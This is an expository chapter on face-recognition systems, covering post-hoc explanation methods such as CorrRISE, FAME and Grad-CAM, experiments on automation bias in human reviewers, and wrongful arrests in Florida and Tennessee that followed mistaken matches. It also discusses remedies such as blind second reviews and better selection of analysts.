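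## What an explanation of a match would add

When a search returns a man instead of his identical twin, the officer sees a photograph and a score, just as after a correct search. Both the officer and the man may reasonably want to know what produced the score. Researchers have developed many ways to explain it, most of them post-hoc, meaning that a second method explains the result after the network has finished. The usefulness of such an explanation depends on what someone wants to do with it.

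### Four uses for an explanation

| Use | Example | Could evidence of reliability serve instead? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking this result | An officer wonders whether to believe a match | Mostly. A likelihood ratio calibrated on similar photographs gives the weight of the match directly |
| Finding faults in the network | A developer suspects that glasses raise scores | Partly. Tests can measure the effect once someone has thought of it |
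| Contesting the result | A man says the software picked the wrong person | Partly. Error rates for pictures like his help, but he also needs facts about his own case |
| Understanding faces | A psychologist asks what makes a face recognizable | No. A network can be accurate without teaching anyone about faces |

An explanation that serves one of these uses may not help with another. Zang and colleagues erased moles from twins' photographs and found that the embeddings hardly changed, a fault that high scores on standard tests had not revealed. An officer who hears of this fault knows to look for moles. But the finding does not explain any particular match or how people tell twins apart.

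An explanation helps check a single result only if it adds information that a good likelihood ratio doesn't provide. For instance, it could show that the match relied on identical glasses in the two photos, which the pairs used for calibration lacked. It might also show that the software had compared the wrong face in a crowded picture, although a record of the search would show that more easily.

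### Mapping the regions that mattered

Many explanations of face matches take the form of a saliency map, a coloured overlay marking the regions of a photograph that raised or lowered the score. One of the easiest methods to follow is CorrRISE, which Yuhang Lu and colleagues published in 2024. Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, ran it with 500 masks per pair. Applied to a picture from a shop camera and a custody photograph, it works like this:

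1. The program covers the shop picture with ten black squares of 30 by 30 pixels in random positions and leaves the custody photograph alone.
2. The network computes the similarity score for this altered pair.
3. The program repeats this with new random squares until it has 500 scores.
4. For each pixel, it calculates the correlation between the pixel's being visible and the score.
5. It colours pixels with a positive correlation as support for the match and pixels with a negative correlation as evidence against it. It then does the same for the custody photograph.

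Four invented masks are enough to show the calculation. Suppose that the man has a moustache in only one of the photographs.

| Eyes | Mouth | Score |
|---|---|---|
| visible | visible | 0.54 |
| visible | covered | 0.60 |
| covered | visible | 0.30 |
| covered | covered | 0.36 |

The average score is 0.57 with the eyes visible and 0.33 with them covered, which gives a correlation of 0.97. For the mouth, the averages are 0.42 visible and 0.48 covered, and the correlation is −0.24. The map would therefore mark the eyes as strong support for the match and the mouth as weak evidence against it.

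The map shows where the network found similarity but not what was similar. It would highlight the area around the eyes whether the two men had similar eyes or wore the same glasses. An officer who expects eyes to matter might find the map reassuring in either case.

Zhang and Günther's own method, FAME, replaces the black squares with tiny changes to the pixels. At each step, the program works out which changes would lower the score fastest and makes them, altering each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range. After 500 steps, it compares the altered photograph with the original. The pixels that changed most mark the regions that matter most, and blurring the speckled result produces a readable map. The method avoids the sharp edges that black squares add to a face, but it is slow.

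An older approach, Grad-CAM, estimates the importance of each region from a coarse grid deep inside the network, often 7 by 7 cells, and enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph. This assumes that each cell depends on the part of the photograph in the same position. Zhang and Günther tested this assumption and found that it fails in deeper networks, where cells at the top of the grid depended on the middle of the face. A Grad-CAM map could therefore highlight a forehead when the network had responded to a nose.

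### Altered images and examples

Counterfactual images come closer to showing what a match depended on. A counterfactual image is an altered version of a photograph that would have led to a different result, such as the same face without glasses. If editing out the glasses lowers the score below the threshold, the match depended on the glasses or on something else that the edit changed.

Researchers can also test a map on images they have altered, because they know which parts they changed. *Found in Translation* (2025) describes pasting another person's eyes onto a face and comparing the result with the original. The map correctly marked the eyes as different and the rest of the face as similar. According to the paper, however, altering one patch may change how the network responds to the whole face, not just to that patch.

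Examples are another kind of explanation. Virani and colleagues' program looked up training images close to each new one, and could show them to the user. For a face match, showing other pairs of equally poor photographs that received the same score, and labelling which pairs turned out to be of one person, would be more informative. An officer who saw that six of ten such pairs were of two different people would learn roughly what a likelihood ratio expresses, without doing any arithmetic.

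### Naming what an embedding contains

No single number in an embedding stands for a facial feature, but a combination of numbers may. Todorov, Rot and colleagues (2026), in *SCOUT*, looked for such combinations in the 512-number embeddings of four recent networks, which did not include FaceNet. The researchers trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each embedding by adding up features from a list of 8,192, using 32 on average.

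To find a feature for baldness, researchers used a program that matches pictures to phrases. It picked out 1,024 photographs that fitted descriptions such as "hairless head" and 1,024 that did not. The researchers looked for features active mainly in the bald group and kept a feature only if at least 80% of the 10,000 faces that activated it most strongly also fitted the description. When they added the feature to the embeddings of other people's faces, a program that turns embeddings back into pictures produced balder faces. The method also found features for smiling and eyeglasses.

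This is progress on a problem that looked hopeless when people could only look at the numbers. A developer could use the eyeglasses feature to find matches that depend on glasses. But the rebuilt embeddings were 34 to 40 degrees from the originals on average, so the list leaves out much of what the networks record.

Todorov and colleagues also measured how much individual features affect matching by adding each one in turn, at full strength, to one photograph of each pair. In the worst case, the share of same-person pairs that the network missed rose from 0.23% to 0.73%. No single feature seems to decide whether two photographs of one person match, at least at their lenient threshold, which allowed one false match in 100. They did not measure whether a shared feature can push two strangers above the threshold, which a wrongly matched man would want to know.

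### Explanations in words

Most officers would probably prefer a sentence to a heat map. Multimodal models can provide one, since they take pictures and text as input and produce text. *VerLM* (2026) describes a model that compares two faces and explains its decision, either briefly or in detail. Researchers have also used general-purpose models to explain the results of separate face-recognition networks. In *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (2025), GPT-4o and Grok-4 produced sensible remarks about eyebrows, noses and jawlines, but Gemini failed to give meaningful explanations.

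GPT-4o corrected some of the network's mistakes. That makes it useful as a second opinion, but it also shows that GPT-4o was describing the faces, not the network. A true explanation of a wrong match would identify what caused the network's error, and a model given only the photographs and the score cannot determine that.

*MLLM-based Textual Explanations for Face Comparison* (Sony, Jain and Ross, 2026) tested explanations written by multimodal language models on 10,000 difficult pairs of face images, many with extreme differences in pose. In one example, GPT-4o correctly matched a profile view to a frontal view and mentioned the similar forehead, hairline and ears. The researchers judged that this explanation relied on features nobody could verify from the two images. They found such explanations frequently, even when the verdict was right, but they give no count.

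Giving the models the conclusions of dedicated face-recognition networks improved their verdicts more than their reasons. Given the networks' scores and decisions, GPT-4o correctly rejected 98.6% of the different-person pairs but accepted only 75.1% of the same-person pairs, and it called many of the others uncertain. A commercial face-recognition system that gives no reasons scored 100% and 99.69% on the same two measures. An officer who overrode that system because of GPT-4o's explanation would usually be wrong.

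An explanation can describe two photographs accurately even when the match is wrong. Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition*, had four multimodal models compare 200,000 pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild and picked out some of their most confident errors. In one, Gemma gave two different people a similarity of 0.92 and described the eyes, nose and mouth as "nearly identical". The researchers considered the description specific and faithful to the pictures. Because the two people looked alike, an officer who checked the description against the photographs would have found nothing wrong with it.

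Estrada-Real and colleagues also gave the models' scores to another model, with and without the written reasons, and asked it for a final verdict. At the threshold where the two kinds of error are equally common, the best combination had an error rate of 1.17% with scores alone and 1.22% with reasons added. When the final model was also given the photographs, the rates were 1.08% without reasons and 1.06% with them. The reasons therefore added almost no information about who was in the pictures. They helped in a few crowded photographs, where they showed that a model had compared the wrong people.

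### Whether a map describes the network

A map can look sensible and have little to do with what the network did. The usual test deletes the pixels the map ranks highest, a few at a time, and measures how quickly the network starts making mistakes. The reverse test starts with an empty image and inserts the highest-ranked pixels first. Zhang and Günther averaged the network's accuracy over each test. A good map gives a low score for deletion and a high one for insertion, and guessing would give 50%. The table shows their results for the deepest of three networks, with the deletion score first.

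| Method | Faces in sunglasses | Profile against frontal view | Distant surveillance images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% / 77.9% | 74.9% / 85.2% | 54.5% / 54.4% |
| CorrRISE | 58.4% / 91.2% | 56.3% / 96.1% | 51.4% / 58.8% |
| FAME | 56.1% / 92.1% | 55.8% / 96.2% | 52.7% / 60.2% |

FAME and CorrRISE clearly find regions that the network uses, and Grad-CAM is much worse. No method does well on the distant images, which are the ones for which police would most want an explanation. Either the network performs poorly on these images or it needs most of the picture to do much better than chance, and in both cases a map that highlights a few regions explains little.

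One weakness of the deletion test is that covering any part of a face makes recognition harder. *Explainable Face Recognition via Improved Localization* (2025) reports that deleting the top 20% of each map reduced the network's confidence by 62.33% on average. Deleting the top 20% of a random map reduced it by 42.50%, so about two thirds of the effect was unrelated to the quality of the explanation. The result also depends on what replaces the missing pixels. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025), which concerns classifiers that confuse similar categories, uses a blurred copy of the image. Zhang and Günther object that modern networks cope well with blur, so blurring a region may not remove its information.

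In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a simpler check. They scrambled a network's parameters, which destroys what it has learned, and made the maps again. Some kinds of map hardly changed, so they cannot explain what the network learned, however neatly they outline the eyes and mouth.

A map can pass this check and still be inaccurate. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) summarizes the later criticism before replying to it. Bilodeau and colleagues proved in 2024 that some widely used methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a network behaves. Others proved that, for most networks of any complexity, finding an explanation that is both simple and faithful takes an impractical amount of computation. For face networks, *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (2025) reports that xFace, which runs the network 2,260 times to make one map,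 sometimes scored no better than chance on insertion and deletion tests.

### Networks that people can read from the start

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and instead use models that people can understand. She reasoned that a post-hoc explanation only approximates the model, since one that matched it in every case would make the opaque model unnecessary. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and a user cannot tell which.

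Rudin's argument is strong where a short list of rules predicts as well as a network, as may happen with loan applications, but nobody has such a list for faces. The older method that measured 27 landmarks was readable but less accurate than people. The network in *Restricted Receptive Fields* is a partial answer to Rudin. It compares faces through small patches, some only 28 by 28 pixels, so each region's contribution is part of the calculation rather than estimated afterwards. It did better on insertion and deletion tests than the post-hoc methods it was compared with.

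However, that test used only pairs that showed the same person, so it did not establish how well the maps explain false matches. The maps also show a user how much the patch over the left eye contributed, but not how the network compared the faces within that patch. They would therefore do little to help the man with the familiar glasses.

### Approximate explanations and the link to the world

Oh defends post-hoc explanations while accepting that they are approximate. Claus Beisbart and Tim Räz describe the dilemma behind this. An account of a deep network that is simple enough to understand has to leave things out, while a complete one would be too complex to use. Scientists constantly learn from simplified models, and Oh argues that they can also learn from an approximate explanation if it leads to a hypothesis that they then test. The knot theorists in Duede's example used their network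 in this way.

The defence works well for finding faults. Suppose that maps of several false matches all highlight the eyes, and a developer suspects that glasses are the cause. The developer can photograph volunteers with and without the same pair, compare the scores, and find out in an afternoon whether the maps were misleading. An officer with one match and one map cannot run such an experiment. Oh limits the defence to scientific models that researchers can inspect and explicitly excludes proprietary systems, so it does not cover most police products.

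The philosopher Emily Sullivan questions whether opacity is the main obstacle. As Oh summarizes her 2022 paper, how much a model helps us understand something depends on the evidence connecting the model to the world. She calls a shortage of such evidence "link uncertainty". A model with too little of this evidence can at most suggest how something might work. To learn how it does work, researchers need outside evidence about the causes, which they can have without knowing every step inside the model.

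The output of Wu and Zhang's network for spotting criminals is weakly linked to whether someone is a criminal, and even a perfect account of the network's parameters would not have strengthened that link. A face-recognition match is much more strongly linked to a person's identity when the photographs are good. The link is weaker for dark or distant photographs, and more testing on those would strengthen it more than a better account of the network's parameters would.

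Sullivan's view is less convincing for individual matches. Even with strong evidence that scores generally track identity, a particular score could have come from the glasses rather than the face. A few such cases may not matter for understanding phenomena, which is her main concern, but they matter a great deal to someone arrested because of one.

### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

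Even a faithful explanation helps people check a match only if it makes them reject more wrong results than right ones. Studies of other image tasks suggest this is hard to achieve. In *The Drawback of Insight* (2024), 225 people saw 60 labeled images, and 48 of the labels were correct. Some participants saw only the label, some also saw a phrase worded like an explanation but with no useful information, and some saw a meaningful explanation that mentioned the object's features. According to the paper's subtitle, detailed explanations can reduce agreement with the system.

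Lower agreement is a benefit only if the extra labels participants reject are mainly wrong. If participants had become ten percentage points less likely to agree with every label, each would have rejected about five more correct labels and only one more wrong one. A police force that wants to know whether maps help its analysts should therefore count both the correct and the wrong labels they reject.

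*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports an experiment in which 14 multimodal AI models judged whether answers about images were right. Adding a plausible explanation lowered the rejection rate for correct answers by about 11 percentage points, and for wrong answers by a similar amount. The explanations mostly made the models more lenient without making them better at telling right from wrong. Padding presented as an explanation did not have this effect, so the models were responding to the content. People may behave differently, but the result is a warning for any force that plans to have one AI system check another's reasons.

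People can also be quick to accept a plausible statement. In *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations* (2026), 40 volunteers had up to 15 seconds to judge whether an AI system's description fitted an image. For one error that was hard to spot, the median response took 2.3 seconds, which suggests that many volunteers did not look closely. Explaining a face match in words encourages the same haste, because checking a remark about the bridge of a nose takes much longer than reading it.

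Explanations sometimes help. *I think you need help! Here's why* (2024) describes a system that offered players hints in two navigation games when it recognized certain facial expressions. Players who received explanations understood the system better, performed better and trusted it more. But they could try an expression and see what happened. An officer can't do that with a single printed match, and the case of the two look-alikes shows that an explanation may accurately describe the wrong man.

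### Contesting a match

Unlike an officer, the person matched wants grounds for having the result reconsidered. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish this aim, contestability, from justification and recourse. Justification concerns whether anyone should use the model at all, and experts can establish it largely from the model's track record. Recourse means advice on getting a better result next time, such as doing another internship before reapplying for a job. Contestability means giving people information they can use to demand that a past decision be revoked or reviewed. The information need only show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review.

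Someone whom the police have wrongly matched needs to be able to contest the match. Recourse is of little use to him, since he can't readily change his face. Huang and Grote ask whether counterfactual explanations can make decisions contestable, using examples from hiring, lending and health. An applicant who learns that she would have got an interview if she had been white has a strong complaint. A man who learns that he would not have matched without his glasses can likewise argue that the software recognized the glasses.

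Many counterfactuals are true of any one result. The match might have failed with a higher threshold, a sharper picture or a different custody photograph, so a vendor or police force could disclose only the harmless counterfactuals. Checking them all takes many tests, because several features may matter only in combination. With three features to check, such as glasses, a beard and blur, there are seven combinations to try, and with five there are 31.

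Some errors have nothing to do with the features that a counterfactual would vary. Huang and Grote imagine a woman whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it recorded her debts wrongly. A counterfactual might happen to expose the mistake, but showing her the record would be simpler. For a face match, the equivalent is showing the man the submitted photograph and the file from which the software took his name.

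In another of their examples, a model predicts that a vegan is at high risk of chronic fatigue, apparently because vegan diets often contain little iron. He has a blood disorder that tends to cause excess iron, so the usual pattern does not apply to him. He has to argue that he is one of the few people an accurate model gets wrong. An innocent twin is in the same position. He knows he has a twin, which no edited photograph would reveal, and that is a better reason for a review than anything a map could show.

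Huang and Grote propose letting people put several counterfactual questions of their own to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the system and the field. They discuss fully automated decisions. If an officer made the decision, the man would also have to find out how the officer had used the match. Still, the proposal would suit a defence lawyer working with a forensic examiner. They could ask the police to rerun the comparison with the glasses edited out or with another photograph of the client. The number of questions would have to be limited, because enough answers could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information. The examiner would therefore have to start with whatever the two photographs most obviously share.

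## How people behave when a face-recognition system gives them an answer

An analyst or officer usually looks at the software's candidates and decides whether one of them is the person in the picture before an examiner or a defence lawyer sees a match. Police rely on this step to catch the software's mistakes, but in most psychology experiments people do it badly.

### Choosing from a list of look-alikes

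The Australian passport office uses face recognition to find applicants who already hold a passport under another name. Software searches existing passport photographs for each applicant's face, and staff check the possible matches. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on this task. They compared real application photographs with more than a million passport images and showed participants the eight most similar faces for each. In half of the lists, they replaced the least similar of the eight with an earlier photograph of the applicant. Participants had to pick out the applicant or say that the applicant was not there.

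| Group | People | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who review candidate lists | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who rejected every list would have scored 50% without finding any applicants. The passport staff checked about 60 lists a day at work and averaged eight years in the job, but those with longer service did no better. The examiners did better because they chose the wrong person less often, though they overlooked the applicant about as often as everyone else.

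Each person in this test judged 180 lists, with at most 18 seconds for each. The time limit does not explain the poor scores, because 36 students with no time limit were right on only 45% of lists for adults and 39% for children. In an older experiment, where researchers chose each set of ten faces themselves, people were wrong about 30% of the time. White and colleagues attribute part of the difference to ageing, since the two photographs of an adult were taken nearly ten years apart on average. But ageing cannot explain why people so often chose somebody when the applicant was not on the list. White and colleagues think this happened because software searching a million faces finds much closer look-alikes than a researcher can. A bigger gallery therefore makes the reviewer's job harder, even if the software is excellent.

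The 48% figure cannot be applied directly to police work. Detectives can take longer and usually have other information about the case, but their pictures are often much worse than passport photographs. The right person was also in half of the lists, whereas White and colleagues cite an estimate that only one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. The finding about experience is more transferable, because the staff were professionals doing their normal task with their normal software. Reviewing candidates for years does little to improve people's accuracy if they rarely find out whether they were right.

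### When the answer comes first

The passport lists came without scores or verdicts. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested how a verdict affects people's own judgement. They gave 376 volunteers in Maryland 12 pairs of faces on paper and asked how certain they were that each pair showed one person or two. Some volunteers saw only the photographs. Others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which supposedly came from a computer or another human. The labels carried no information, because each pair was labelled "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the other half.

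| Label | Same-person pairs accepted | Different-person pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% |

The labels might have distracted people from the faces, or they might have changed how much resemblance people required before answering "same". Signal detection theory, a standard method in the psychology of perception, separates these possibilities. If *H* is the share of same-person pairs accepted, *F* is the share of different-person pairs accepted, and *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, then

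sensitivity = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

Sensitivity measures how well someone distinguishes pairs of photos of the same person from pairs of different people, and a higher criterion means that they require more resemblance to call a pair a match. Sensitivity was about 1.25 with the "same person" label and 1.37 with the "different people" label, a difference within the margin of error. The criterion was about 0.05 with the "same person" label and 0.27 with the "different people" label, a difference outside the margin of error. The volunteers could still tell the faces apart about as well as before, but the "same person" label led them to accept less resemblance as a match, much as a lower threshold does in software.

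Of the volunteers, 18% distrusted other people's ability to identify a face and 8% distrusted a computer's, but labels from both sources swayed them equally. Knowing a colleague's conclusion may therefore influence an officer's judgment as much as knowing the software's result.

An effect of eight percentage points on different-person pairs is modest. The volunteers were untrained, saw only 12 pairs, and did not know how often the source was right. Analysts who believe their software is rarely wrong might follow it more. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, also found that wrong labels influenced people's answers. The effect seems to grow when faces are harder to see. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, report that the algorithm influenced people more when the faces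 were masked, and a dark picture from a shop may well have the same effect.

### Better than alone, worse than the system

The labels in Maryland were right only half the time, so following them could not help. In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) gave people a much more accurate system. In their first experiment, 53 people judged 84 pairs of faces alone, then another 84 with the system's answer shown. The researchers truthfully told them that the system would be right 97.6% of the time. In the second experiment, 48 other people also saw a similarity score. The last row of the table comes from *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), a later study of 129 people.

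| Experiment | People alone | People with the system's answers | System alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carragher and Hancock, answer only | 75.5% | 83.5% | 97.6% |
| Carragher and Hancock, answer and score | 76.2% | 86.6% | 97.6% |
| Hua and colleagues | 65.3% | 78.9% | 92.3% |

The system's answers helped in every experiment, but people would have done much better by accepting all of them. In the first experiment, the average participant got about 14 of the 84 pairs wrong. The system got two wrong, so at least 12 of the participant's mistakes came from overruling a correct answer. Participants also accepted some of the wrong answers. Their accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points on pairs where the system wrongly matched two different people, although this figure is based on only two pairs.

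Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion against other available evidence, explains only the second kind of mistake, following the system when it is wrong. The participants mainly had trouble knowing when to follow the system. In another experiment, Carragher and Hancock made the system err only on easy pairs, which at least 89% of people normally judge correctly, and participants still often accepted its wrong answers.

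Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, tested 160 people with a system that was 95% accurate. Those who had more trust in automation relative to their own ability improved the most with its help. A few people reached 100%, but the average remained below the system's own score. This supports trusting a system only if tests have shown it to be accurate on similar photographs.

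Hua and colleagues showed participants each pair of faces for two, five or ten seconds and asked for their answer, then showed them the system's answer and asked them to decide again. On pairs that the system got wrong, participants gave up correct answers of their own, and accuracy fell by 31% of its starting level in the ten-second condition and by about 45% in the other two. They changed their minds mostly when they were unsure. Those who had been guessing switched to a wrong answer from the system in 33% of such trials, compared with 7% for those who had been "definitely" sure.

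All of these systems were partly artificial. The real network behind them judged every pair correctly, so the researchers created errors by reporting the wrong answer for the pairs closest to its threshold. Unlike an analyst, Hua and colleagues' participants could not look at the faces again before their final decision. The experiments also tested single pairs, so they resemble a passport gate more than a police search. For police, the most worrying result is that people so often failed to correct the system's errors, because human reviewers are there to correct them.

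### Scores and criminal records

Police software often shows a candidate's score and criminal history beside the photograph. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, tested the effects of both on 149 American adults. In each of two tasks, participants compared a surveillance picture from a real case with three candidates, all of them presumably innocent. In one task, the candidates had randomly assigned scores of 98, 90 and 84. In the other, a random candidate had convictions for similar crimes, another had been in prison at the time of the crime, and the third had served in the Coast Guard.

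Participants rated the candidate with a score of 98 as looking more like the robber than the candidate with a score of 84, with averages of 4.2 and 3.2 out of 7. But they were equally likely to pick any of the three candidates as the culprit. Criminal history did change whom they picked. Of the 84 people who chose somebody in that task, 51% chose the man with similar convictions and 26% chose the man who could not have done it because he was in prison at the time.

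Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some participants noticed the word "prison" and missed the dates. This is likely, since only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes in a simple test of what they had read. The men's race also differed between the tasks, as the men with scores were white and the men with histories were Black. It is therefore uncertain whether a criminal record sways people more than a score. Still, 74% of participants in one task and 57% in the other accused an innocent man, although the candidates did not resemble the culprits very closely.

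### Two men arrested for crimes in Florida

In 2023, police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, were looking for a man who had allegedly tried to lure a child away from a McDonald's. An investigator at the neighbouring Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran grainy surveillance pictures through face-recognition software, which matched them to a man called Dillon (Robert in Reason, Richard in CBS News). Dillon told the police that he had been about 300 miles away at the time, where he lived and worked. According to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, the match was the key evidence police used against this alibi.

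Police charged Dillon, who was later cleared. In June 2026 he sued the Jacksonville Beach Police Department and others with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). He argues in the complaint that police let the software "stand in for an investigation". American police need probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds, to arrest someone. The Jacksonville sheriff, T.K. Waters, had said of the case in 2025 that he would probably throw a detective out of his office for offering a face match as probable cause.

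The sheriff's own office was by then involved in another such case. In April 2025, a man in Jacksonville bought a car from someone he met in a grocery store's car park, discovered it was stolen, and reported it. Investigators ran footage from the car park through the software, which returned Jalil Richardson, the "85 percent match" mentioned earlier. Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and his time cards showed he was at work during the sale.

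Police arrested Richardson in North Carolina. He spent 33 days in custody there and, after his transfer to Jacksonville, another 53 days in jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. Richardson told the local station Action News Jax that he had lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

The sheriff's office replied that face recognition was "just one tool in a large toolbox" and that it was incorrect to assume it had decided the arrest. The only other tool Reason could identify was a photo line-up, which investigators showed to the witness and his brother. The office's statement may be accurate, but it does not establish that police had separate evidence against Richardson. His photograph would be in the line-up only if he were already a suspect, and the software is the only known source of that suspicion. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not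 to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) similarly concludes that police there treated candidate matches as probable cause when they should have treated them as leads.

US marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, at her home for bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Software had matched her to a video of a woman using a fake military ID. Her bank records later showed that she was in Tennessee, buying cigarettes, at the time of the fraud. Accounts of her time in custody differ, and Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work* alone gives four, five and six months. The article also reports that Tennessee held her for four months before her transfer to Fargo, where the jail released her on Christmas Eve. If so, she spent at least four months in custody, and the headline's five months is plausible.

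### Why the known cases do not give a rate

By June 2026, the ACLU had identified at least 15 people in the United States, including Dillon and Richardson, whom police had arrested since 2019 because of wrong face matches. This count doesn't show whether such arrests are very rare or whether there have been many more.

Calculating a rate would require a count of police searches or of the arrests that followed. Stewart and Kukucka cite a government report that untrained staff at seven federal agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches. Dividing 15 by 60,000 would be meaningless because that figure excludes local police searches, which led to the Florida arrests.

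The count of 15 is also a minimum. Dillon, Richardson and Lipps were all hundreds of miles from the crime and could eventually prove it. A man who lives two streets from the shop and was home alone that evening has no time card to prove where he was. If he pleads guilty to get a shorter sentence, or never learns that the case began with a search, he will not be counted. The known cases are good evidence of how the procedure can fail, but they probably overrepresent people with unusually good alibis, so they are weak evidence of its failure rate.

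### How one mistake passes every check

Several people approved Lipps's arrest. The officer in charge appears to have compared the woman in the video with Lipps's driving licence photograph and social media accounts. Police then signed a statement of probable cause, and prosecutors agreed there was enough evidence to charge her. Fargo's police chief, David Zibolski, later defended the department by citing the prosecutors' decision. But if the officer's comparison added only more pictures of the same face, everyone who approved the arrest relied on the same piece of evidence.

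The software selects people who look like the culprit, so an officer who compares the photographs will usually see a resemblance even if the candidate is innocent. A second officer will usually see it too, so their agreement confirms only that the software found a similar face.

A photo line-up has the same weakness, and the usual way of choosing the other photographs makes it worse. In Dillon's lawsuit, the ACLU explains that police surround the suspect's picture with "fillers", photographs of people known to be innocent, whom they choose for their resemblance to the suspect rather than to the culprit. When the suspect comes from a face search, his may therefore be the only picture chosen for looking like the man the witness saw. A witness who honestly picks the most familiar face is then likely to pick him.

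A likelihood ratio shows roughly how much this weakens the witness's evidence. Suppose a witness would pick the real culprit from a line-up 60% of the time. An innocent man whom police suspected for reasons unrelated to his looks might be picked 5% of the time, giving a ratio of 60 to 5, or 12. If software had selected him for his resemblance to the culprit, the witness might pick him 40% of the time, and the ratio would be only 1.5. In the earlier invented search of a million faces, 32% of candidates were the right person. Being picked by the witness would raise that to about 85% with a ratio of 12, but only to about 42% with a ratio of 1.5. These percentages are invented too, and nobody knows the real ones for a particular line-up. A second witness would not solve this, because the same resemblance could mislead both.

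A check is independent of the match only if its result does not depend on what the suspect looks like. Richardson's time cards and Lipps's bank records met this condition, and so would phone location data or fingerprints from the stolen car. Such evidence can also point towards guilt, so it is as useful to detectives as to defence lawyers.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Stewart and Kukucka suggest hiding the scores, shuffling the candidates, and removing biographical details. There is some evidence from fingerprint examination that the order of the candidates matters. Stewart and Kukucka describe a 2012 study in which Itiel Dror and colleagues shuffled the results of computer searches before examiners saw them. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top of the list and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was.

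For faces, the best test of hiding similarity percentages found little benefit. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, worked with Italy's forensic police, whose software always returns 50 candidates. They showed 180 untrained people ten lists of 50 faces, and half of the lists included the person sought. Averaged over the different screen layouts, participants were right on about 64% of lists without similarity percentages, 58% with them, and 59% when told to ignore them. These differences were not statistically significant, but with 60 people in each condition, the study could easily have missed a small benefit from hiding the percentages.

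Hiding a score can also remove useful information. Carragher and Hancock's participants did slightly better when they saw the system's score as well as its answer, although the two groups took part in separate experiments. But a criminal record is irrelevant to whether two photographs show the same face, so removing it from the analyst's screen at this stage loses nothing useful, and Stewart and Kukucka's experiment gives some reason to think it would help.

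The layout of the list made a clearer difference in the Italian study. When the person sought was absent, participants who saw the candidates in a grid wrongly chose somebody 28% of the time, compared with about 40% for those who saw them one or four at a time. Stewart and Kukucka had recommended showing candidates one at a time, based on research with eyewitnesses. That advice may not suit analysts, who have the picture on the screen, while eyewitnesses work from memory. Shorter lists may also help. Carragher and Hancock cite a 2018 study by Heyer and colleagues in which both novices and professionals made more errors as lists grew longer. Noyes and Hill describe police searches in South Wales that returned 200 candidates. But a shorter list is more likely to leave out the right person, especially when the picture is poor.

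Another proposal is to have analysts record their own judgement before they see the score. Hua and colleagues' participants did almost exactly this and still abandoned many correct answers afterwards. The record is still useful because a court or supervisor can see from it that the analyst was unsure until the software answered. Carragher and Hancock also cite research in which averaging the separate judgements of people and algorithms was more accurate than either alone. That works only if the person has not seen the algorithm's answer, which is possible when an examiner compares two given photographs but not when the software has chosen the candidate.

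In a blind second comparison, another analyst judges the photographs without knowing the first analyst's conclusion. Stewart and Kukucka recommend this but did not test it. Howard and colleagues' result supports it, since labels attributed to a person were as influential as those attributed to a computer. A blind second analyst could catch a careless mistake or an unjustified "yes", but would be much less likely to catch a false match with a close look-alike, because the two faces would look just as similar to both analysts. The comparison would reveal more if the second analyst received several similar faces without knowing which one was the suspect.

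The evidence for choosing better reviewers is stronger. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023) reports scores on the passport-office test of 76% for seven super-recognizers, 69% for forensic examiners and 46% for students. The specialist groups were very small, and even the super-recognizers got about a quarter of the lists wrong. But White and colleagues found that individual passport staff scored from 20% to 85%, so a police force could probably gain a good deal by testing its analysts and assigning reviews to those who do well. Many reviewers have no training. Stewart and Kukucka cite a finding that only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed a formal course.

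A police force could also measure its reviewers' mistakes during ordinary work. White and colleagues suggest adding known matches to candidate lists to see how often staff find them. Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding people who cannot be guilty, such as someone who died before the crime. If an analyst picks one of them, the force knows the choice is wrong before anyone is arrested.

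## When relying on an unexplained match is wrong

Suppose a police force tests its software on dark footage, calibrates the scores and has its most accurate analysts review the matches. An officer there may be justified in believing a match, but that does not make it right to arrest the man identified. Unlike the belief, an arrest takes away his freedom, and the officer has to be able to defend the arrest to him.

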